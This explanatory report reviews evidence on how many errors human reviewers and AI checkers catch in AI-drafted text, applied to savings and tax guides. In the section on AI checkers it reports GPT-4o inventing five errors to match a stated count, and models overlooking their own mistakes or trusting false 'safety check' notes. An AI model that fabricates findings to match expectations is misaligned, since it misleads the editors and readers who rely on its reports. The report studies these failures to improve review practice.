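In *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, research for the UK's Department for Transport, members of the public discussed a plan to have AI draft replies to letters. Even after hearing about the safeguards, some wanted more reassurance that humans would "properly quality check" the drafts. This suggests that some people want to know what a review involves, and that the word "reviewed" alone would probably not be enough for them.

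Other readers may trust a label too easily. In the experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, a financial planner's label made the source seem more knowledgeable. If "reviewed by a human" has a similar effect, it will raise trust in a guide however briefly the reviewer looked at it. A more useful label would name the reviewer and list what they checked, so that readers could tell whether they had checked the facts or only the spelling.

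### Corrections and withdrawal

Bloomberg, the financial news company, began putting AI-written summaries on its articles in January 2025 and relied heavily on corrections. Price (2025), in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries*, quotes a New York Times report that Bloomberg had to correct at least three dozen of them by late March. The Washington Times (2025) describes one that wrongly claimed the steelworkers' union opposed a mill owner's plans.

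Bloomberg responded that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. That is compatible with the 36 corrections, which would be 1% of 3,600 summaries. But corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed, and Bloomberg did not explain in its statement how it arrived at the 99%. It also stressed that journalists have full control over whether a summary appears, before and after publication, but that control does not require them to read every summary.

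Withdrawing faulty text works better for summaries than for guides. When Bloomberg removes a faulty summary, readers still have the full article. A publisher that withdraws a guide to pension tax leaves readers with nothing in its place. It therefore has more reason to correct the guide and keep it online, as CNET did with its older AI-written guides. A notice explaining the change also helps earlier readers who return to the page, though most will never see it.

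Corrections are harder still when a chatbot answers users directly. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat's live conversations and flags possible problems for staff, who can use them to improve later answers. But a taxpayer who has received a wrong answer has no public page to check for a correction. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers.

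## How many machine errors do human reviewers catch?

In the studies that come closest to measuring how many machine errors human reviewers catch, the share ranged from one in 13 to more than nine in ten. Professional transcriptionists caught the most, checking a computer's draft against a recording of a doctor's dictation. Reviewers who mainly read the draft and relied on what they already knew usually caught fewer than half of the errors.

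None of these people was an editor checking a consumer guide. Researchers could easily test editors directly by putting a known number of errors into AI-written savings guides, giving the guides to working editors, and counting the corrections. Experiments like this seem to be very rare, so most of the evidence comes from doctors, volunteers and journal reviewers.

### Two journalists and an AI script

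*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) comes closest to a newsroom test. Students, and later two professional television journalists from US local stations, used an AI tool to turn news stories into short acted videos for social media. An editor then listed the problems in each video. The professionals' six videos had 14 problems in total. Nine of these, including four of the six major ones, came from the AI's script, and the journalists had filmed them without noticing.

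In one script, a character offered to "start training my own railings". The editor asked the journalist if this was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

The figure of nine out of 14 leaves out the problems the journalists fixed before filming, so it isn't a catch rate. They said they had edited about half of the scripts. Given the nine AI errors they missed, they would have caught 80% if they had removed 36 others, but only 25% if they had removed three. Most of the problems were also matters of style, such as empty dialogue and confusing names for characters. Neither journalist's third video needed any changes, so they may have learned quickly what to look for, though three videos each is very little evidence.

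Published articles provide some indirect evidence. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used detection software to identify AI-written articles in US newspapers and found that these were 8.2 times as likely to contain hallucinated claims as articles the software classed as human-written. Some errors therefore got past whatever review the newspapers did, but outsiders don't know how many errors the drafts contained or whether an editor read them.

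### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a much better test, a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

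On average, the doctors caught about one in three of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, so the result doesn't depend on a single unfair example. Only one doctor caught all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

This is worrying for publishers because the doctors were experts in the subject and each text was only a short reply to one patient. An editor checking a pension guide may know much less about pensions than these doctors knew about medicine. However, this was a simulation and no real patient would have received the replies, so the doctors may have checked them less carefully than they would at work.

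In practice, doctors can also ignore a draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several trials in working clinics, where staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of these trials, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors, so patients are probably safer than the one-in-three catch rate suggests. This matters because about 7% of drafts in a simulated test with questions from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

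A publisher can't count on the same protection, because it adopts an AI tool in order to use the drafts, and an editor who threw away four out of five would soon face complaints. Even heavy editing can miss errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that clinicians in live trials almost always needed to edit the drafts they used. But a doctor can shorten a draft and make it sound friendlier while leaving a wrong dose in place.

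In another study covered by Hu and colleagues, retina specialists rated the quality of answers to 21 typical patient questions. They gave higher ratings to answers an expert had produced with GPT-4's help than to answers from an expert or an AI system alone. The combination can therefore improve a text, though quality ratings don't measure how many errors the expert removed.

### From 63.6% to 7.8%

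*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. It reports the most impressive figure for human review, which reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

That result comes from speech recognition, an older kind of AI. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care. The percentages are the shares of notes with at least one such error.

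| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The drop from 63.6% to 7.8% was therefore the work of two people. The counts in the table show how much each of them contributed:

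share of errors removed = (errors before − errors after) / errors before.

The transcriptionists removed (468 − 41) / 468 ≈ 91% of clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed (41 − 21) / 41 ≈ 49% of those that remained. For all errors, the figures are 94% and 29%. These are net figures, so they slightly understate the true catch rates if reviewers introduced new mistakes.

The transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors before the doctors checked the notes, so it would be unfair to conclude that the doctors were worse at checking. The transcriptionists could also work from the recording, while a doctor may have had to remember what happened, and half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature.

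But some doctors probably signed their notes without reading them carefully. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

These results may slightly overstate the transcriptionists' accuracy. The researchers had the transcriptionist's version in front of them when they listened to each recording to establish what the doctor had said, so they could have repeated some of its mistakes. Finding errors was hard even for them. Two people separately marked the errors in a sample of the notes, and each missed about 22% of those the other had found. Most of the missed errors were small slips in ordinary words, but the reviewers' only task was to find errors, and they had the correct text available.

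### Were speech-recognition errors easier to see?

Many of the errors in the dictated notes were easier to spot than an LLM's errors usually are, because a reader could tell that something was wrong without hearing the recording. For example, the software wrote "cereal" for "serial" and "driving an Academy" for driving a Camry. About 84% of its errors were in ordinary English rather than medical details.

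Other errors read as fluently as LLM text. The software changed a 17-year-old into a 70-year-old, "inadequate evaluation" into "adequate evaluation", and the drug Rapamune into Verapamil. Even so, after the transcriptionists' review, medication errors fell from 186 to 15 (92%) and errors in figures fell from 214 to 12 (94%). If the transcriptionists had relied on spotting odd sentences, they should have caught far fewer of these. They probably caught them by listening to the recording, which had the right drug and the right age.

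An LLM's draft is harder to check in this way because it may contain a statement that matches nothing in the source. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written medical notes contained a hallucination, and that the notes left something out from 3.45% of sentences in the original conversations. Assessors judged 44% of the hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. In the dictated notes, 5.7% of the software's errors were clinically significant. The two definitions of a serious error differ, but LLMs seem to make fewer errors than dictation software, and a larger share of those errors seem to be serious.

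The survey *Ambient AI in primary care* included 141 UK family doctors who used these newer tools. Of these doctors, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes, and about the same proportion said they corrected nearly every note. Many of them are therefore checking the notes, but the survey can't measure how well, because doctors can't report the errors they missed.

### Reviewers miss errors in human writing too

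Reviewers also miss many errors in text written by people. In two experiments at the British Medical Journal, researchers put deliberate faults into research papers and sent them to the journal's own reviewers. In the first, by Fiona Godlee and colleagues in 1998, reviewers commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. In the second, by Sara Schroter and colleagues in 2008, reviewers found fewer than three of nine major errors in the first paper they received.

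A journal reviewer mainly judges whether research is sound enough to publish, and one who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the other errors. An editor, however, has to correct them all. Even so, the experiments show that experts can read a text closely enough to give an opinion on it and still miss most of its errors.

Published papers still contain many mistakes. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 published papers about AI and examined all 316 possible mistakes it reported. They confirmed 263, or more than four per paper. When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker found only 60% of them, so the papers probably contained more mistakes than it reported. This study doesn't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch either, because nobody counted the ones they had removed before publication.

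Some of what reviewers miss takes no expertise to spot. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents hundreds of apparent examples of undeclared AI text in academic publications. They include chatbot phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update", which authors, reviewers and editors all left in.

### Trusting the machine

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence. A related problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who expects an AI draft to be right can have both biases.

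In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell when an AI system was wrong. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants made a guess, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. When the researchers had put the questions to the model directly, it had got exactly one of each person's four wrong.

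After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

The results also include a catch rate, though the researchers didn't present it as one. Each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's own answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) reached the right answer. Tossing a coin would have given about 50%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to agree. The researchers credited 40 successes, or 21% of the 192 cases, to people who caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its responses.

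People also rejected some right answers. The overall score implies that they were correct about 82% of the time when the model was:

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.71.

They lost more by overruling right answers than they gained by catching wrong ones. A reviewer can damage a guide in the same way, by "correcting" a surprising rule that the AI got right. The formula given earlier for errors in print assumes that this never happens.

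The participants had no training in these subjects, and the model is long out of date. A tax editor should do better on tax. But AI drafts help a publisher most on subjects its staff don't know well, and on those subjects an editor is in much the same position as these participants.

In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when they were wrong. Confirmation bias could explain this, because it is easy to search for a claim instead of checking whether it is true. For example, an editor who searches for "£12,000 cash ISA cap" will find plenty of articles about it and may stop before reaching the news that it was cancelled.

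Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI was, which is one argument for having subject experts review AI advice.

### Fluent wording

Good writing can lead reviewers to make fewer changes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit human-written and AI-written abstracts of scientific papers, and offered a reward for getting them past expert reviewers. When participants didn't know the source, they changed the AI-written abstracts less and rated them as more readable. They edited both kinds about equally when they knew the source.

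Hazra and colleagues measured how much people edited, not how many mistakes they caught, so their study doesn't prove that fluent wording hides errors. The reviewers were about equally willing to accept both kinds of abstract, and the AI-written ones may have needed less work. Still, a savings guide can be well written and give last year's tax rate, so its fluent paragraphs need as much checking as its clumsy ones.

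*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) examined actual mistakes by asking 30 beginners to write audio descriptions, the spoken commentary that describes the action in a video to blind people. They sometimes started from scratch, sometimes from a poor AI draft and sometimes from a good one. Those with the good draft kept 93% of it on average.

The good draft for a paper-folding video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 people corrected it, although they could play the video while editing. A description of a nerve cell placed a circle around the wrong part, and only two of 15 people changed the sentence at all. The participants did correct a statement that a horizontal fold was diagonal, which is an easy error to see. Wrong figures in a savings guide are more like the wrong angle, which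 people have to check on purpose, since 4.2% looks no stranger than 4.5%.

The draft's wording also influenced people improving it. One participant noticed that the AI's draft for a scene from the film *Tangled* didn't mention that a character was hiding. The participant added this but still called her "the woman", as the AI had, instead of Rapunzel. Do and colleagues point to similar findings in translation, where people correcting a machine's version may accept a flawed sentence or touch it up when they should rewrite it.

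### What isn't on the page

An AI draft can lead people to leave out something they would otherwise have included. In a cooking video used by Do and colleagues, an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder appeared prominently on the screen, but both AI drafts omitted it. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote their own description included the baking powder, compared with six of the 14 who edited an AI draft.

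The groups are small, but the comparison is unusually useful because everybody had the same video. People who write from scratch have to work out what the audience needs, whereas people given a draft tend to check whether each sentence is right, and no sentence in the draft mentioned baking powder. An editor working on an AI-written guide to Lifetime ISAs could similarly fail to notice that the £4,000 limit is missing, even though they might have included it automatically when writing the guide alone.

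In the dictated notes, omissions seem to have been harder to catch than other errors mainly for reviewers without a full record to compare with the draft. Missing words made up about a third of the software's errors. Transcriptionists, who could hear the missing words in the recording, removed 94% of these omissions and 95% of other errors. The doctors who then signed the notes removed 24% of the remaining omissions and 32% of the remaining errors of other kinds.

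AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

### Rare errors and busy reviewers

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up searching too soon.

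Reading a guide is a different task from scanning a picture, so the effect may differ in size. If it applies to guides, better AI will make reviewers less effective. Suppose an old tool makes ten errors in a guide and the editor catches 60%, leaving four. A newer tool makes only two, but the editor has come to trust it and catches just 30%, leaving 1.4 on average. The guide is better, but the editor now removes fewer than one error instead of six. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, four drafts in 18 were faulty, and doctors whose AI tool goes wrong less often than that might catch less than a third of its errors.

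Very bad drafts create a different problem by keeping the reviewer busy. Both AI drafts of the cooking video left out the baking powder, but five of the eight people with the good draft restored it, compared with one of the six with the poor draft. The poor drafts in the study were very repetitive and needed far more correction, and Do and colleagues suspect that this work drew attention away from the missing ingredient. With so few people, chance could account for part of the difference. Still, an editor who spends an hour fixing sentences could easily forget to check what the guide has left out.

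The effect of deadlines is less clear. The cooking video experiment varied the quality of the draft but not the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when people had more to think about at once, and a tight deadline could well have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues say that doctors under pressure to finish their paperwork often only skim a note before signing it. That fits the question marks left in the signed notes, but it doesn't prove that more time would have removed them.

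### What this means for a savings guide

| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | Software's draft of a dictated note | 94% (91% of clinically significant errors) |
| Doctors signing the notes (Zhou and colleagues) | The same notes after correction | 29% (49% of clinically significant errors) |
| Beginners (Do and colleagues) | AI drafts with a missing ingredient | 43% |
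| Members of the public (Recchia and colleagues) | A chatbot's answers on specialist subjects | 38% |
| Primary care doctors (PcMED Project) | AI-drafted replies to patients | 33% |
| Journal reviewers (Godlee; Schroter) | Research papers with planted faults | 25% to 29% |
| Beginners (Do and colleagues) | An AI draft with a wrong angle | 8% |

An editor who checks a guide line by line against the official rules has a harder task than a transcriptionist who checks a transcript against a doctor's recording. The recording contains everything the doctor said, in order, and can't go out of date, while the rules for a savings account may be spread over several government pages, some of them out of date. A catch rate of around 90% is therefore closer to the best an editor could hope for than to what a publisher should expect.

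An editor who reads the guide through and looks up only what seems doubtful is more like the primary care doctors. The doctors caught about one error in three, which is probably the best available guess for this kind of review, but it comes from only 20 people and four faulty drafts. Editors know less about the subject than the doctors did, but they may be more used to checking facts and could spend more time on a guide for thousands of readers than the doctors spent on a message to one patient. The result can also be worse, since CNET's editors missed five errors in its guide to compound interest.

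The public's 38% applies best to a general editor working on an unfamiliar subject, although a question with two possible answers is much easier to check than a guide. The 8% comes from a single error and a handful of beginners, so it is not a reliable estimate for editors in general. It does show that nearly all reviewers can miss a wrong figure when it is specific and plausible.

The difference between these catch rates grows when a draft contains several errors. If each error is equally easy to catch, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, then

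chance that a guide with three errors comes out clean = (catch rate)³.

If reviewers caught 91% of errors, about three-quarters of such guides would have no errors left after review, compared with about one in 27 if they caught one error in three. Real errors, like the three in the short ISA draft described earlier, are not equally easy to catch, so the true proportions could be quite different.

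## What makes review catch more, and what does it cost?

Reviewers catch more errors when they compare every claim with a source than when they read a draft and look up only what seems wrong. The best AI checkers now find between half and three-quarters of the errors that researchers plant in test documents, sometimes for a few cents each, but they raise false alarms that somebody has to investigate. Checking every claim in a guide this way can take almost as long as researching the guide from scratch, so a publisher has to decide which guides need it most.

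### Deciding before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing can make a draft's omissions easier to notice. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it, people see the same information as the AI system and commit to their own answer before they see the system's. An editor could read the official page on Lifetime ISAs and list the limits, deadlines and penalties a saver needs to know before opening the draft. If the draft left out the £4,000 limit, the editor would notice when comparing it with the list.

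*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this approach reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's advice, at least for one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

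Nobody seems to have tested whether editors of consumer guides catch more when they list the essentials first. The closest evidence is the cooking video experiment, in which people who wrote from scratch were more likely to mention the baking powder than those who started from an AI draft. Listing the essentials is a small part of writing from scratch, so it may bring some of the same benefit.

### Checking one claim at a time

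An editor's sources are more scattered than a transcriptionist's recording, and the effort of finding them can affect how well the editor checks. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than solving the problem oneself. A publisher can reduce that effort by having its AI tool attach the supporting sentence from an official page to each claim. The editor then compares two sentences instead of searching a website, but must still check that the page is current.

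Attached evidence can also make a wrong answer look right. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it relied on. They identified 84% of the right answers as right but only 55% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is little better than guessing.

AI checkers also do better when they take claims separately. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. Notes that falsely said a safety check existed reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

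Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. When the researchers had one model verify each note in a separate request and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. The models were auditing code, which is different from checking a savings guide, but a publisher could still take the easy precaution of deleting phrases such as "verified against GOV.UK" before giving a draft to an AI checker.

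Checklists have a mixed record. In a pilot by Liu and Gao, a model judged ten of 30 pairs of code samples correctly without help, but only five or six with a checklist. After working through the list, it was more likely to declare the code safe. Similarly, an editor could stop looking for problems after ticking off every listed condition.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a larger test, which used research papers from eight fields with errors planted in them. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors when it read each paper in one go, and 72% when the software took the paper one passage at a time, applied a fixed list of checks and kept a running summary. Those changes were tested together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone.

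The wording of a checklist probably matters too. A specific question such as "Does the guide give the £4,000 Lifetime ISA limit?" is much harder to tick by mistake than "Is anything missing?", but someone has to update it whenever the rule changes.

### Second readers and planted errors

If two readers each catch one error in three and their misses are independent, both miss 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of errors, so together they catch 56%. The true figure is lower because real readers often miss the same difficult errors. A second reader adds most by checking for different problems, such as missing conditions, while the first compares figures with their sources.

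If the two work separately, a publisher can also estimate how many errors both of them missed:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found.

If reader A finds 12 errors, reader B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate will be too low if the readers tend to miss the same errors.

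Publishers could also plant known errors in drafts. The X-ray experiment suggested that people search less carefully when errors are rare, so planting them regularly might keep editors alert. There seems to be no trial of this with editors, but it would at least measure their catch rate. An editor who finds 30 of 50 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 60%, give or take about 14 points.

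Planted errors have to be realistic. Litvak found that AI models caught the first set planted in psychology papers too easily for the test to be useful. It became hard enough only when Litvak also deleted information from the papers. A publisher would also need software that blocks publication until every planted error is removed.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

In the second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, red highlighting on doubtful measurements roughly doubled the share of people who chose the right car, by prompting them to ask again. Among people with highlighting who had asked for the full comparison in one question, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up about the pair of cars with doubtful figures, compared with five of 24 for a routine pair. The extra questions took time, and about half of the people given doubtful figures still didn't ask a useful one.

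*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or coloured words. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups, with no significant differences. Colouring words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, so they may have relied on the scores instead of checking.

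The two studies differ, perhaps partly because a car's cargo space is easy to look up again, whereas some participants struggled with the medical questions even after searching the web.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. It also notes that a model can repeat a false claim so consistently that the claim appears certain. The cancelled £12,000 cash ISA cap could easily go unmarked for this reason. An editor can use the marks to decide where to start but still has to check the unmarked sentences.

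### How many errors AI checkers find

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a test with 4,123 planted errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, including research reports, insurance contracts and legal texts. To score a point, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

GPT-4o did best, finding 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its reports were correct. The average document had 4.2 errors, so GPT-4o found nearly three per document and made almost five incorrect reports. Two second-year finance students who checked a sample of 100 documents found about half of the errors, but around 84% of their reports were correct.

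GPT-4o found 91% of impossible dates, such as 30 February, but only 27% of wrong legal references and 22% of calculation errors. The errors it missed most often could do real damage in a tax guide. In one false alarm, it rejected "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's results, probably because its training text ended before that year.

The scoring counted a report as a failure if it identified the right sentence but gave the wrong label, although such a report would still have helped an editor. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because it wrote the planted errors and helped filter them. The test dates from May 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. The newer GPT-5 found 50% of the errors in a small set of 56 English documents, and 57% of its reports were correct. Those documents differed from the ones in the May test, so these results don't show that GPT-5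 is worse.

More recent models still miss many errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in Chinese technical standards, which follow explicit rules on structure, terminology and words such as "shall" and "may". The best model working alone found 52% of the errors, while a group of two experts and three trained graduate students found 83%. The researchers then built a system that had separate AI agents look for different types of error, added simple rule-based scanners and merged the results. With this system, GPT-5.5 found 73% of the errors, up from 51%.

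| Test | Documents | AI checker | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Chinese financial documents | GPT-4o | 67% |
| He and colleagues | English financial documents | GPT-5 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese technical standards | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | Chinese technical standards | GPT-5.5 with separate agents | 73% |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
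| Nguyen and colleagues | Research papers in eight fields | GPT-5.5, one passage at a time | 72% |

A checker could spot most of these errors from the document itself or from general knowledge. Consumer guides often contain another kind of error, such as a rule that was correct last month but has since changed. A checker has to search the web and find the right page to catch those.

The wording of the request also affects the results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), asking two weaker models to verify a paper, rather than simply review it, raised the share of errors they found from 12% to 22%. Telling a model how many errors to expect can lead it to report false ones. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told AI proofreaders how many errors a passage contained, sometimes falsely, and the GPT and Claude models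 mostly reported about that many. In one case, GPT-4o found a single real error when given no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and made up five more.

### The cost of false alarms

In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, or four cents for each planted error it caught. It caught 71 planted errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments. Some of the other comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked. An editor who spent one minute on each comment would need about 51 minutes per paper, and that time would cost far more than the AI.

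Nguyen and colleagues also studied a public version of their review tool, where users voted down 283 comments. An AI system sorted these by the likely reason for the downvote and classed 71% as false alarms, trivial points or unreasonable requests for detail.

The checker in *To Err Is Human* used one AI model to find mistakes and another to remove false alarms. This filtering saves editors time but may discard real errors. A publisher might reasonably accept more false alarms for a guide to pension tax than for a list of gift ideas.

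### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A model that wrote an outdated rule into a guide may approve the same rule when it checks the guide. Suppose a model normally misses 30% of errors but misses 80% of its own. If it wrote a draft with ten errors, its check would leave about eight of them instead of three, and the publisher wouldn't know unless somebody compared the guide with official sources.

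*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mistakes overlapped more among larger, more accurate models, so better AI won't necessarily reduce the overlap.

Song also tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the test can't measure how often Claude misses its own mistakes.

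Other tests support using different models. Litvak ran the same models three times and found no additional errors, but pooling the findings of the general-purpose models from three companies brought the total to 91 of 100. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models together found 83%, compared with 72% for the best one. Pooling also combines the models' false alarms.

Different models can still make the same mistake, as when every tool in the Which? test got the rule on flight compensation wrong. The safest check is to consult the official rule or someone at the organisation that applies it.

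### Does a person with AI beat either alone?

The analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. To combine results from very different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Here, g is the difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

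Pairing people with AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same set-up was used to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

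Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on newer systems. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

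A pensions expert who reviews a pensions guide resembles the people identifying birds. A general editor who overrules the AI on pension tax is more like the people judging hotel reviews, and could make the guide worse.

In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI answered the same question and the person made the final decision. An editor and an AI checker can divide the work instead, and the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. That finding was only a correlation, but people and AI seem to notice different things. On an average paper in Nguyen and colleagues' study, human reviewers and AI systems both commented on about seven paragraphs, and the AI systems alone commented on another 15. The human reviewers raised nine broader concerns that no AI system mentioned, such as whether the work was new.

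*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92% of the time, while those of three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But when the AI reviewers were correct, their criticisms were more significant.

If an editor catches one error in three, a checker catches two in three, and their misses are independent, together they could catch

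1 − (2/3 × 1/3) ≈ 78%.

This assumes that the editor accepts every correct report, which is unlikely after a long run of false alarms. An editor with a checker should therefore do better than an editor alone. Whether the two together do better than the checker alone depends on how well the editor judges its reports, and this still needs testing with consumer guides.

### How many errors reach readers

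The catch rate and the number of guides together determine how many errors a publisher prints:

published errors = guides × claims per guide × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If an AI drafts 100 guides with 40 claims each, and 2% of the claims are wrong, the drafts contain 80 errors, an average of 0.8 per guide. These figures are illustrative, and the 40 claims should include any essential condition that the draft leaves out.

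| Catch rate | Guides with at least one error | Errors per 100 guides |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 55% | 80 |
| One in three | 42% | 53 |
| 70% | 21% | 24 |
| 95% | 4% | 4 |

The percentages in the middle column assume that errors occur, and reviewers catch them, independently. With a 70% catch rate, for example,

share of guides with an error = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)⁴⁰ ≈ 21%.

Real errors often cluster. If all 80 were in ten badly researched drafts, only 10% of the drafts would contain an error.

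AI also lets a publisher produce more guides, so the total number of published errors can rise even with review. At an average of 0.8 errors per guide, 100 unreviewed guides contain 80 errors. If the publisher produces 500 guides at the same rate and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 120 are published. To keep the total from rising above 80, reviewers would need to catch at least 80% of the errors, or 1 − 1/k when output is multiplied by k. A reader who opens only one guide is still better off with the reviewed version, which has 0.24 errors on average. The total harm depends on whether the extra guides attract extra readers.

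Reviewers sometimes introduce errors as well. Counting these, the formula becomes

published errors = guides × [claims × error rate × (1 − catch rate) + new errors per guide].

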